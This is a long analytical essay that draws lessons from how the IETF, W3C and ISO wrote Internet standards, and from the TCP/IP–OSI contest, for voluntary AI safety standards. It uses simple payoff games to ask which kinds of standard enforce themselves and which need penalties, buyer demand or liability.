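# What Internet standard-setting teaches about open technical standards for AI safety

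## What open standards are and who writes them

A technical standard is a published specification that many parties agree to follow so that their products work together or meet a common level. Examples include the format of a web page and the procedure two computers use to open a connection. The Internet and the Web rest on such agreements. A Korean phone can load a page from a Brazilian server because the makers of both followed the same public documents, with no contract between them. Most of these documents are free to read and implement, and no authority orders anyone to use them. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies are now trying to write comparable standards for AI safety, which would cover testing, documenting, reporting on or limiting AI systems to reduce harm. They can learn from the Internet's long record. Everybody adopted some of its standards, a few companies shaped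 others, and the market ignored many.

Standards are voluntary, partly by definition. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes Internet protocols, as guidance for anyone who wants to do a certain thing: "this is the description of how to do it". The IETF does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards. It asks only that people who claim to follow a standard really do so. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also treats compliance with a standard as voluntary, whereas compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. A government can still make a standard binding by writing it into law or into its purchasing rules, as several did with OSI, a family of network protocols that lost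 to the Internet's own.

Nottingham (2023), in *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators*, calls Internet standards quasi-voluntary. Nobody forces a company to adopt one, but once everyone else has, a company that wants to be on the Internet has little choice. The pressure comes from the need to connect with others who use the standard. Safety standards mostly lack this pressure, because a firm that skips a safety test can go on selling to the same customers.

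### Four senses of "open"

People call a standard open for at least four reasons, and a given standard may meet only some of them. Participation is open when anyone may help write the standard. Access is open when anyone may read the text, and preferably the drafts and minutes too. Implementation is open when anyone may build what the text describes without paying the holders of patents it depends on, which is usually called royalty-free. Control is open when no firm can change the text by itself.

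Standards are often open in some of these four ways but not others. A company can post a file format on its website, let anyone read and use it, and rewrite it next month without asking anybody. That format has open access and perhaps open implementation, but not open control. Dozens of countries may vote on every change to a standard that readers have to buy. A text that is free to download may describe a patented technique, and the patent holder may charge for its use on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms. An AI developer that publishes its own safety tests and calls them an open standard usually means that others may read and run them, but its competitors will also want to know who can change them.

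### The IETF, the W3C and ISO

The IETF dates from 1986, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Introduction to the IETF*, and has no members in the ordinary sense. People take part as individuals, and their employers give them no extra standing. The IETF counted 8,590 participants in 2025; of those who answered its community survey, 53.3% worked in business, 22.2% in academia and 8.3% in government. Anyone may post a draft, which one of the working groups (138 were active at the end of 2025) may then adopt and revise. The group decides by rough consensus, which means a proposal passes when the group has considered and answered every objection, even if some people still disagree. The IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, explained in Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025) that no decision at a meeting is final until the group has confirmed it by email, typically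 over one to three weeks, and that all the working papers are free to read without a login. Online participation is free for anyone who cannot pay, so only the three large on-site meetings a year carry an unavoidable fee. The IETF publishes finished documents as RFCs, a numbered series that goes back more than fifty years. It received 3,274 drafts in 2025 and published 208 RFCs, which include advice and background papers as well as standards.

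The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the standards for web pages and browsers. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, founded it in 1994, and it became a separate non-profit organisation in January 2023. Its members are organisations, about 335 in January 2026 according to the W3C's *Who we are*, and their dues pay for most of a staff of about fifty. Larger organisations pay more. On a fee schedule that the W3C publishes in euros, most non-profits and government agencies pay 7,800, and a company with revenue between 51 and 400 million pays 21,200. According to *Who shapes Web standards* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025), working groups are open only to members, staff and invited experts, while anyone may join a community group. Many ideas begin in community groups, but only a working group can produce a W3C standard, called a Recommendation. In July 2024 the W3C had 141 community groups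 and 43 working groups. Groups work by consensus, with one vote for each organisation, and the membership reviews a text before it becomes a standard. A patent policy keeps the standards royalty-free.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers far more subjects, from screw threads to quality management. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country and more than 170 in all. People and companies cannot join, so a company that wants a say goes through its national body. Committees of interested countries draft the text, and the full membership then has three months to comment and vote. Under ISO's published rule, a draft passes if two thirds of the countries participating in the committee approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If a committee has 30 participating countries and 60 countries vote in total, the draft needs 20 approvals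 from the 30 and fails if 16 of the 60 vote against it. ISO publishes an approved draft as an International Standard, which it usually sells.

| | Who may take part | Who may read the text | Royalty-free? | Who controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Anyone, drafts included | Often, but patent holders may charge | Working groups, by rough consensus |
| W3C | Members, staff and invited experts; anyone in community groups | Anyone | Yes, by policy | Member organisations, by consensus and review |
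| ISO | Delegates of national bodies | Mostly buyers | Not always; RAND terms are acceptable | National bodies, by vote |

### Adoption, capture and neglect

Standards bodies tend to count what they publish, which is a poor measure of what they achieve. Three outcomes matter more, and an outsider can check for each.

Adoption is the share of products in use that conform to the standard. The RFC Editor's *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a 2008 document by Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba, counts a protocol as successful if it meets its original goals and is widely used. A standard can be widely used and still do nothing about the problem that prompted it. Adoption also depends on what is counted. If eight of ten AI developers follow a safety standard but the other two serve most of the world's users, adoption is 80% by developers but lower by users, which is the count a regulator would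 care about. Endorsements don't count as adoption. Neither the IETF nor the W3C certifies products, as Nottingham points out, so even for Internet standards the evidence has to come from examining the products.

Capture is control of a standard's content by a party whose interest differs from the standard's stated purpose. Interests can't be observed directly, so one way to look for capture is to count who holds the seats and editing posts. In the W3C groups that write or steer standards, Xavier and colleagues found that 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1 for total concentration, was 0.68 in these restricted groups and 0.44 in the groups open to everyone. They suspect that the membership fee keeps out smaller organisations. Google had 693 representatives, and the four companies or foundations with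 the most representatives were all browser makers.

Concentration is milder at the IETF but has grown. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found that the ten largest employers of RFC authors accounted for 35.4% of authors in 2020, up from 25.6% in 2001. In *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) followed the data to 2023 and found that the range of organisations widened at first, then stayed level or narrowed.

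Such figures show who is in a position to capture a standard, but not whether anyone has done so. Browser makers fill the W3C's groups partly because they must build what the groups specify, and a Web standard would go unused without them. The leading firms also change. Microsoft's share of RFC authors had fallen from a peak of 3.3% to 0.7% by 2020, while Google, absent before 2006, had reached 3.8%. A convincing charge of capture therefore has to identify a disputed passage that was settled as the dominant firms wanted and against the purpose of the standard. Critics made that charge over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), the W3C standard through which browsers play copy-protected video.

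Published standards often go unimplemented, which is easy to miss because the documents stay in the catalogue with all the others. The direct way to find out is to ask, as Christian Huitema did in a study that the RFC Editor published in 2021. He drew 20 RFCs at random from those published in 2018 and asked their authors whether anyone had implemented and used the technology. He also found that citation counts were a poor guide to whether a technology was in use.

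McQuistin and colleagues used a set of 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 that experts had sorted by whether they reached widespread use. A rule that guesses "success" every time scores 0.757 on the paper's measure of accuracy, which implies that roughly 153 of the 251 succeeded. The remaining two fifths include protocols with some users, so the rate of outright neglect is lower. These RFCs came from a body full of engineers who expected to build what they wrote, so an AI safety standard should not count on doing better.

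### Four kinds of AI safety standard

The term "AI safety standard" covers four kinds of documents that have little in common beyond the name. They differ most in how much an outsider can verify.

Standards for formats and signals specify how one system passes information to another. This kind of standard most resembles the Internet's own. In January 2025 the IETF chartered its AIPREF working group to write one, a signal that website owners can use to state how AI systems may use their content. That signal concerns publishers' rights more than safety, but a format for reporting AI incidents or labelling AI-generated images would work in the same way. Anyone can check whether the signal is well formed, but checking whether an AI company obeys it is much harder.

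Test methods specify how to measure a property of a system, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes one called AILuminate, which grades chat systems by how often they respond unsafely to a large set of hazardous prompts. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test. But a test method doesn't set a pass mark by itself, so a developer whose model scores badly hasn't broken any rule.

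Management process standards describe how an organisation should run itself. The best-known is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and review its own performance, and an independent auditor can certify that it does. A company could meet these requirements and still release a dangerous model, because the standard contains no threshold that a model has to meet.

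Limits on conduct state what a developer must not do, either at all or until some condition is met. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, commits signatories to define in advance what level of severe risk they will accept, and to proceed with a model only if it stays within that level. Signing is voluntary, though the AI Act behind the code is law. Limits come closest to what most people want from a safety standard, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the company holds the evidence and usually sets the limit itself.

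As of December 2026, several bodies are writing standards of these kinds, and none is accepted by every developer. ISO has published its management standard, and the IETF has its group on signals. Meta refused to sign the European code when it came out. In September 2026 the press reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The field was already crowded before then, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. It describes firms that do not know which standards to comply with or whom to hire to check. If standards bodies copy existing rules, they keep the field simple but entrench any flaws in those rules, and if they write better ones, they add to the number of standards.

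## Work out whether developers gain by adopting the standard

Before arguing over the wording of a proposed standard, its drafters should work out whether a developer that follows it ends up better off than one that ignores it. Some standards are self-enforcing because each firm loses by leaving once the others follow. With other standards, a firm saves money by leaving and keeps most of the benefit, so someone has to make leaving unprofitable. Two small games show how to tell these kinds of standard apart. In each, two firms decide separately whether to adopt a standard. The payoffs are imaginary and could be in millions of dollars.

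### A protocol that enforces itself

Suppose two firms can each build the same communication protocol into their products. Building it costs a firm 3 and is worth 10 to that firm, but only if the other firm builds it too, because both ends of a connection must use the protocol. If both adopt, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. If neither does, each gets 0. A firm that adopts alone loses 3. In the table, Firm A's payoff comes first.

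| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 7, 7 | −3, 0 |
| A does not | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

When both have adopted, a firm that drops out goes from 7 to 0, whether or not anyone notices or complains, because it has cut itself off. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein uses "self-enforcing" in this strict sense for agreements between states. The loss from defecting has to be immediate and come from the defection itself, rather than from how others respond to it.

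But the table has a second stable outcome, in which nobody adopts. A firm that puts the chance of the other adopting at *p* expects a payoff of 10*p* − 3 from adopting, so it will adopt only if *p* is above 0.3. A good protocol can go unused for years because each vendor is waiting for the others, which is part of why IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system, spread so slowly. Even a self-enforcing standard needs someone to start adoption, perhaps a big customer or a leading vendor that publicly commits to it.

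The firms may also disagree about which protocol to use. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) sets out a model in which a common design is worth more to everyone than separate ones, but each firm gets a bonus if its own design wins. If the bonus is 2 in the example above, the winner gets 9 and the loser 7. Both would rather have either protocol than none, but they may still fight hard over the bonus. A firm may also favor a design because it wants to protect products it has already sold, has a head start in building that design, or owns patents on it. Two rival designs for 56K modems seem to have put off buyers until the industry settled on a compromise that combined elements of both. Once the firms have settled on a protocol, though, the loser does better by complying with it.

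### A safety test that does not

Now suppose that a safety test costs the firm that runs it 4. Each test also spares both firms a loss of 3, perhaps because an accident at one developer would bring lawsuits and hurried regulation on the whole industry. If both firms test, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only one tests, it gets 3 − 4 = −1 and the other gets 3.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
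| A skips | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A firm always gets 1 more by skipping the tests. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other firm tests, and 0 instead of −1 if the other firm skips. So both skip and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and adding firms would not change it. If ten firms all tested, each would get 26, but one that quietly stopped while the others continued would get 27.

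Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised political scientists for treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, when coordination problems have very different properties. Stein argued that convention alone can sustain agreements to coordinate, while agreements that resolve a dilemma need some way to detect cheating and secure compliance.

The same distinction applies to AI standards. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favour private, voluntary standards for AI over traditional regulation, but concede that firms have more incentive to adopt some standards than others. Firms have strong reasons to adopt standards that make products work together, whereas a standard for reducing algorithmic bias, for example, costs a firm money and may bring it nothing in the short term. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*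 (2026) proposes rules for how laboratories should back up their safety claims, and recognises that its own proposal has this problem. A laboratory that is alone in opening its claims to hostile replication has to pay for the extra documentation and loses time, in a business where speed brings funding, staff and customers.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an inspector has probability *p* of catching a firm that skips the test, and charges it a penalty *F* if caught. Skipping then lowers a firm's average payoff by *pF*. If the other firm tests, a firm gets 2 by testing and 3 − *pF* by skipping. If the other firm skips, the firm gets −1 by testing and −*pF* by skipping. In both cases testing gives the higher payoff when *pF* exceeds 1, so each firm then adopts the standard whatever it expects its rival to do.

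A 25% chance of detection and a penalty of 6 are enough to deter a firm from skipping tests, because the expected penalty is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and the firm gains only 1 by skipping while its rival tests. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 0.6, so the firm expects 2.4 from skipping and 2 from testing. The penalty would then have to be above 10 to deter it. Announcing a heavy fine is cheaper than hiring good inspectors, so a standards body or legislature will be tempted to rely on the fine. In theory, a large enough fine can make up for weak inspections, but only if firms believe it would be collected.

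Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise 10% of the firms that ran the test, an honest firm expects to lose 0.6 in penalties, and a firm that skipped the test expects to lose 1.5. The difference of 0.9 is less than the test's cost of 1, so skipping the test is again more profitable. An unreliable test therefore weakens enforcement even when inspections are frequent.

The threshold of 1 is specific to this example. In general, the expected penalty has to exceed what a firm saves by skipping the test, which is the cost of the test minus the firm's share of the benefit. If the test delays a launch and costs 40 instead of 4, the firm saves 37 by skipping it, and at a 25% chance of detection the penalty has to be above 148. A fine that would deter a small company may not deter a developer racing to release its next model.

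Both firms would be better off with an adequate penalty for not testing, because each would end up with 2 instead of 0, and nobody pays the penalty when everybody tests. Together they could spend almost 4 on inspections and still gain, so rival developers have a selfish reason to set up a body that inspects them all.

### What the numbers leave out

Demand from buyers can serve the same purpose as a penalty. If hospitals will pay a developer at least 1 more for a tested model, the developer gains by testing even if no rival does. This requires buyers who can tell a tested model from an untested one and who care about the difference.

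Liability works in a similar way. Mueller and Yoo point out that American law already holds firms responsible for injuries caused by their carelessness, and that a firm can offer its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not proof, that it took reasonable care. If running the test cuts a firm's expected damages by more than 1, the firm will run it. Mueller and Yoo also rely on reputation and the threat of regulation. In their example, companies that move to a more lenient standards body risk a public backlash, which may bring on the laws they hoped to avoid. This argument is weaker for most standards, because the public has never heard of them.

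Repeated dealings can also make testing worthwhile. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each will stop testing for good once it catches the other skipping. Skipping gains a firm 1 this year, but if it is caught, it loses 2 in every later year. If each firm always sees what the other did, testing is the better choice as long as the chance of the game lasting another year is above one third. If a firm catches only a quarter of the skipped tests, that chance must be above two thirds. Some economists would also call this self-enforcing. Stein would not, because the penalty comes from the other side's response. He doubted that states could depend on it, because they can't assume the game will go on indefinitely and the stakes are so high that they fear being cheated. Developers who expect one company to pull decisively ahead within a few years are in much the same position.

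The game leaves out two things that make the problem worse. First, the 3 is only the firms' own loss. If an accident would also do 100 of harm to the public, the test would be far more valuable to society, but the firm would have no more reason to run it. Second, penalties can have side effects. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites some evidence from studies of individual contracts that coercive sanctions crowd out voluntary compliance. A developer that used to test because its engineers thought it right might start to treat the fine as a price for not testing.

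### Placing the four kinds of AI safety standard

Standards for formats and signals belong in the protocol game. A format for reporting AI incidents is useful only if others can read it, and once developers and regulators share one, a developer with a private format has to translate everything. But the format determines only how a report is written. The duty to report belongs in the safety-test game, because telling a regulator about its own accident hurts a developer and mostly helps others. The IETF's work on signals about AI use of online content divides the same way. Publishers and crawler operators both gain from a shared vocabulary, but an operator whose crawler ignores the signal still gets the page. If a proposal includes promises that companies will both understand a signal and obey it, each promise needs to be tested separately.

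Test methods are harder to place, but they belong in the safety-test game. Buyers choosing between models are in the protocol game, because they can compare results only when several developers use the same method. But a developer has to pay for the test and may have to publish an embarrassing score. One that expects a top score will gladly take part, while one that expects a poor score gains by staying out or by picking a test that makes its model look good. Mueller and Yoo's description of model cards, the documents in which developers disclose how they built and tested a model, supports this. They report that the cards vary widely between companies and often lack the detail an outside evaluator would need.

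Management process standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 also start out in the safety-test game, but buyers can move them out of it fairly easily. A certificate helps the firm that earns it win customers, whatever its rivals do. If enough customers ask for one, the firm's private return exceeds the cost and no penalty is needed. But customers are then paying for the certificate itself, so the firm has an incentive to get it as cheaply as the auditor allows.

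A developer that holds back a model loses customers to its rivals. Whether this makes limits on conduct a version of the safety-test game with much higher stakes depends on how dangerous the developers think the conduct is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to start a process in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one again, and so on. Starting is worth 1 to the player who starts and does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2*r*.

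This is a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 3/4, for example, each player does better by starting, but if both start, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. At *r* = 1/4 both gain by starting, so neither wants a limit. At *r* = 3/2 a player that starts harms itself more than it gains, so no rule is necessary.

Conitzer then assumes the opposite, that the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, however many players start. At *r* = 3/2, a player does best to hold back if the other does, but if the other has already started, it gains by starting too. He compares this to two tenants of a duplex that may be highly flammable, who both like candles. If your neighbour is burning candles anyway, giving up your own won't save the house. The dilemma never arises on this assumption, because below *r* = 1 both players gain by starting, and above it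 a limit is self-enforcing once each player trusts the other to keep to it.

The standard should therefore emphasize monitoring over fines, because each player in the flammable house needs to see that the other is holding back. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, made the related argument that international standards can build trust among competing AI labs. But each developer estimates *r* for itself, and one that believes *r* is 1/4 will break a limit that seems obvious to a rival that believes it is 3/2. Conitzer suspects that the way risks combine lies between his two assumptions, and he doesn't think anybody understands the risks well enough yet to call the process safe.

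A drafter can sometimes make a safety test work more like a protocol by tying the two together. Suppose the protocol in the first game accepts connections only from firms that have passed the test in the second. Two firms that comply with both get 7 + 2 = 9 each. A firm that drops out loses the connection and keeps only the 3 from its rival's testing, so it is worse off by 6. A lone adopter gets −4, so the combined standard is harder to start than the protocol alone. The tie is also fragile, because a firm that refuses to connect to an untested partner gives up 10 to defend a test that is worth 3 to it, and both sides will be tempted to make an exception. The tie holds only if the software refuses automatically and can check that a pass is genuine.

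### Is AI enough like the Internet?

The case for an "IETF for AI" is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the Internet's core protocols, made it in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM. They complain that AI has no body like the IETF to write open standards through which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) and models can communicate. They also want neutral registries for things like agent identifiers. They argue that people trusted the Internet's protocols because no company or government owned them.

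At a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum, Cerf compared a chain of agents to the parlour game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes from player to player (Digital Watch, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). Two new protocols, agent-to-agent (A2A) and the model context protocol (MCP), are meant to prevent this. Cerf added that well-designed protocols could make clear which agent was responsible for what, so a company worried about liability has its own reason to implement them carefully.

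In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) instead argues from process, saying that decades of Internet governance taught people to include the Global South from the start, give civil society a voice, and not leave decisions to governments or businesses alone. This advice could be sound even if AI had nothing technical in common with the Internet, and payoff tables are not relevant to it.

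There are two arguments on the other side. The first is that AI has no equivalent of the Internet's root, the master list from which computers start when they look up a domain name. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates names and addresses, manages this list. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld said that everyone had to use the same root for names to work everywhere, so whoever controlled it had real power. He contrasted this with language models, which people can copy, retrain and run themselves, and doubted that control over computing supply or distribution platforms could constrain people as much. The second argument comes from Charles Mok, in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He said that the Internet's pioneers wanted one Internet for the whole world, whereas hardly anyone wants one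 AI, because most users and governments want more choice.

The other part concerns incentives. McElroy asked whether technical governance is relevant if OpenAI, Google and Meta can operate without interoperability standards. At the 2025 session William Drake, a long-time participant in Internet governance debates, recalled that governments had cooperated on telecommunications because radio signals interfere with each other and telephone networks have to connect. He could not see which parts of AI absolutely require such cooperation, and he did not expect American and Chinese companies to "join an AI engineering task force and hum their support" (IETF groups hum to gauge agreement). Alejandro Pisanty, another participant, asked why these companies would agree to limit themselves.

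The argument about the DNS root applies better to ICANN than to the IETF, which doesn't run the root. IETF protocols spread because firms gained by using them, and A2A and MCP could spread the same way. AI's lack of a comparable root matters more for safety tests and limits on conduct, where a single point that everybody must pass through would make inspection and punishment easier.

Each side is right about the incentives for different standards. Drake's question has an answer in the first game, where firms want a common rule because the payoff from following it depends on others following it too. Agents that have to work together meet that condition, so Cerf's proposal is strongest for them. Most of what people mean by AI safety does not meet it, and for those standards an exact copy of the IETF would lack the enforcement they need. Pisanty gave an example of what can take the place of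 enforcement by a standards body. Companies in the domain name business agreed to joint governance, he said, because they feared that the American government would otherwise impose strong competition rules. That threat served as the penalty in the second game. Andrew Campling, speaking from the floor, drew a harsher conclusion from social media, where a few dominant companies have had no commercial reason to cooperate. He would impose a duty of care.

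We can't tell from the games who should write a protocol once firms want one. Roxana Radu observed at the same session that the AI giants seem to prefer writing their own standards and sharing them through their programming interfaces, instead of negotiating them in an open forum. That is enough for coordination alone, since both firms get their payoff of 7 whoever writes the standard, but the company that wrote it can also change it.

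## When to standardise and whether to mandate, from TCP/IP and OSI

The US government twice tried to get a self-enforcing protocol started on computer networks, and succeeded only the first time. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department made its research network reject the old protocol in favour of TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still underlies the Internet, and most of the network converted within months. From August 1990 a rule required federal agencies to buy products that supported OSI, the rival family of protocols from ISO, but TCP/IP kept spreading and the government dropped the rule in 1995.

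AI safety standards involve the same two decisions. Drafters can write down what developers already do or design something better in advance, and governments can make a standard compulsory before or after someone has shown that it works.

### How OSI came to contain two designs

The historian Andrew Russell, in *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), traces the contest between TCP/IP and OSI to a disagreement about packet switching, the technique of cutting a message into small blocks that a network can carry separately. Louis Pouzin, a French engineer, wanted the network to handle each packet independently, as the post handles letters. IBM and the telephone companies wanted virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a connection and then sends all the packets over it, as in a phone call. That design fitted the way the telephone companies already worked, and they were anxious to protect their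 revenue.

In 1972 supporters of Pouzin's approach formed the International Network Working Group, with Vint Cerf as its first chairman. They agreed on a protocol after several years of debate, and in 1975 Cerf and Pouzin submitted it to the CCITT, the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards. The telephone engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky and untested. A year later the committee published X.25, which used virtual circuits. The decision suited the telephone companies, but the Internet's engineers would later also recommend against standardising untested designs.

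Cerf resigned as chairman and joined ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn directed a small community of contractors in developing TCP/IP. IP moves packets from one network to another, and TCP makes sure they all arrive. Many of the others continued their effort at ISO. In 1977 the British computer industry proposed an ISO committee to write standards that would let any maker's computers work together, which would also expose IBM and the telephone monopolies to competition. Charles Bachman, an American database expert, chaired it. He divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate groups could work on them in parallel.

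The old disagreement continued in OSI. Bachman and the French engineer Hubert Zimmermann allied with the telephone engineers, who still insisted on virtual circuits. Neither side gave way, so OSI included both designs as options, which made it larger and more complicated. ISO published the general model in 1984.

Options can undermine a communication standard. *GOSIP Overview*, a guide for American federal managers from about 1991, warned that two products could each comply fully with OSI and still fail to communicate because their makers had chosen different options. Workshops around the world therefore had to write further standards, called profiles, specifying which options to use. National governments also wrote profiles, and some chose virtual circuits while others chose Pouzin's approach.

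### The 1983 cut-off

TCP/IP got its start from a military order. In July 1980 Major Joseph Haughney told the people responsible for each computer on the ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network, that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had ordered standard protocols for all the department's networks. TCP and IP would replace the old protocol, NCP, over the next three years, and he suggested they start budgeting for the software (Haughney, 1980, *ARPANET Newsletter*).

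Sixteen months later, in the detailed *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, Postel (1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch to TCP/IP and told every organisation with a computer (a "host") on the network to begin work by January 1982. When the plan appeared, TCP/IP already ran on several kinds of machine, and the first host to use only TCP/IP was in service.

During the changeover, hosts that had only the old protocol could not talk to hosts that had only the new one, so a few relay computers with both would pass messages between them. Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of old-only hosts by the number of new-only hosts. If the 200 hosts had split evenly, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. He expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, which would hold the peak to 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982. On 1 January the load would drop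 to zero. Postel called these numbers speculative, but they show the benefit of a firm end date, since without one somebody would have had to keep the relays running until the slowest host converted.

The network itself enforced the date. According to BTW Media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover*, the computers that forwarded packets refused the old traffic and returned a code meaning "administratively prohibited". The operators rehearsed this for four hours on 1 October 1982, and for longer in November and December. Administrators who needed more time had to submit a justification, a conversion schedule and a list of the hosts their site needed to reach. In January the operators published a list of exceptions, which covered 44 addresses or ports. All but one had an end date, the latest being 1 May.

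The conversion was still messy. On 23 December 1982 Howard Wactlar of Carnegie Mellon University told colleagues, in a message preserved in *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982), that the university had reasonably stable communication with only five other sites and that they should expect several months of poor service. The manufacturer of one of the university's systems had released its TCP/IP software on 15 December, about two weeks before the deadline. When somebody tested the network at the start of February, 115 of its 200 listed addresses accepted a remote login over TCP. Another 40 were dead, perhaps only because the machines were off.

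### The order to buy OSI

After converting its own network, the government began planning to leave TCP/IP. A committee of the National Research Council (1985), which advises the government on science, found that the Defense Department used TCP widely and was nervous about changing it. The committee expected ISO's alternatives to be on sale soon and recommended moving to them gradually. The department's leadership agreed. According to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*, Assistant Secretary Donald Latham wrote in July 1987 that OSI would become the department's only mandatory suite two years after the government formally adopted a profile. In the same memo he called the OSI protocols experimental, because hardly anyone had used them in operation.

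A month earlier, the trade press had reported that the Corporation for Open Systems, which existed to promote and test OSI products, had picked TCP/IP for its own internal network because its computer supplier, Sun Microsystems, didn't yet support OSI.

The government published its profile, GOSIP, in August 1988, and purchases had to comply with it from 15 August 1990. *GOSIP Overview* gives three official reasons for the rule: to stimulate product development, to cut costs and to make systems from different vendors work together. The first reason implies that there were too few products, and the guide found only a "smattering" of certified ones, most of them immature. But the federal government was the largest single buyer of networking equipment, and it hoped that vendors would build whatever it promised to buy.

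Agencies could easily satisfy the rule without using OSI. Under the *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), issued by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, an agency head could waive the requirement if it harmed the agency's mission or cost too much, but had to explain the waiver in writing and notify two committees of Congress. Agencies had little need for waivers, because the rule let them buy other protocols as well "for the indefinite future". An agency could buy OSI software to comply and use TCP/IP for its networking. The rule also applied only to buying. When NIST proposed a replacement in 1994, the engineer Milo Medin pointed out in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179* (1994) that the new text would cover use as well as acquisition.

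During the debate over that proposal, Tech Monitor reported that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule had stayed in its wrapping. It cited unnamed "observers" and gave no count, so this is weak evidence on its own. But Scott Bradner, who helped to run the IETF, also wrote in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that use of TCP/IP was growing despite the rule, and that the people who had to make networks work had been "voting with their designs for quite a while".

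The protocol game, in which adopting is worth 10*p* − 3, explains why an agency might buy software and not install it. Let *p* now be the share of the agency's correspondents who use the protocol. If one in ten uses OSI, installing it is worth 10 × 0.1 − 3 = −2, so the agency does better not to install it. GOSIP changed what agencies bought but did little to change *p*. In 1983, by contrast, a host could expect nearly everyone to switch to TCP/IP on the same day, and at *p* = 0.9 adopting is worth 6.

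By 1993 the government had doubts, and NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel, nine staff members from federal agencies, to reconsider the question. In announcing the panel, NIST conceded that vendors sold fewer products for OSI than for TCP/IP. The panel published a draft in January 1994 and received 81 comments. NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides* report that American organisations favoured the draft by two to one, while comments from abroad opposed it by three to one and most standards organisations were strongly negative. Few federal agencies commented, although the rule applied to them.

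In its final report that May, the panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. It advised agencies to choose according to interoperability, cost, existing equipment and what was on the market, as summarised in NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement a year later, less than five years after it became binding, and named the IETF beside ISO as a source of acceptable standards.

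### Why TCP/IP won

In *Data Communications Strategy*, Jerry Mulvenna and his NIST colleague Boland (1996) list four causes of TCP/IP's growth. Mulvenna had run the government's OSI test network, so he had no obvious reason to favour TCP/IP. By their account, the defence research agency paid universities to do much of the original research. It then paid to have TCP/IP built into Berkeley's version of Unix, an operating system that universities used widely. Sun Microsystems put the same code into its own operating system, and the National Science Foundation built a national network on TCP/IP.

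Three of these four causes are public spending. CEIMIA, an AI centre in Montreal, likewise credits the US government's preference for IP in a 2025 report. That explanation is incomplete, because the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's leadership preferred OSI and wrote that preference into binding rules. Both camps had government money behind them, but the research agencies paid for software that anybody could install, whereas GOSIP mostly offered vendors future sales if they built products first.

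Internet engineers' favourite explanation for TCP/IP's success over OSI is working code, and the NIST paper supports this. IETF participants built implementations while drafting, so they found mistakes early. The OSI committees did not, and their standards were complicated and incomplete. OSI did have some running code, and from the mid-1980s vendors could test their products against each other on the government's test network. By then, however, the committees had settled the general model, and the government's conformance tests mainly covered the lower four of the seven layers.

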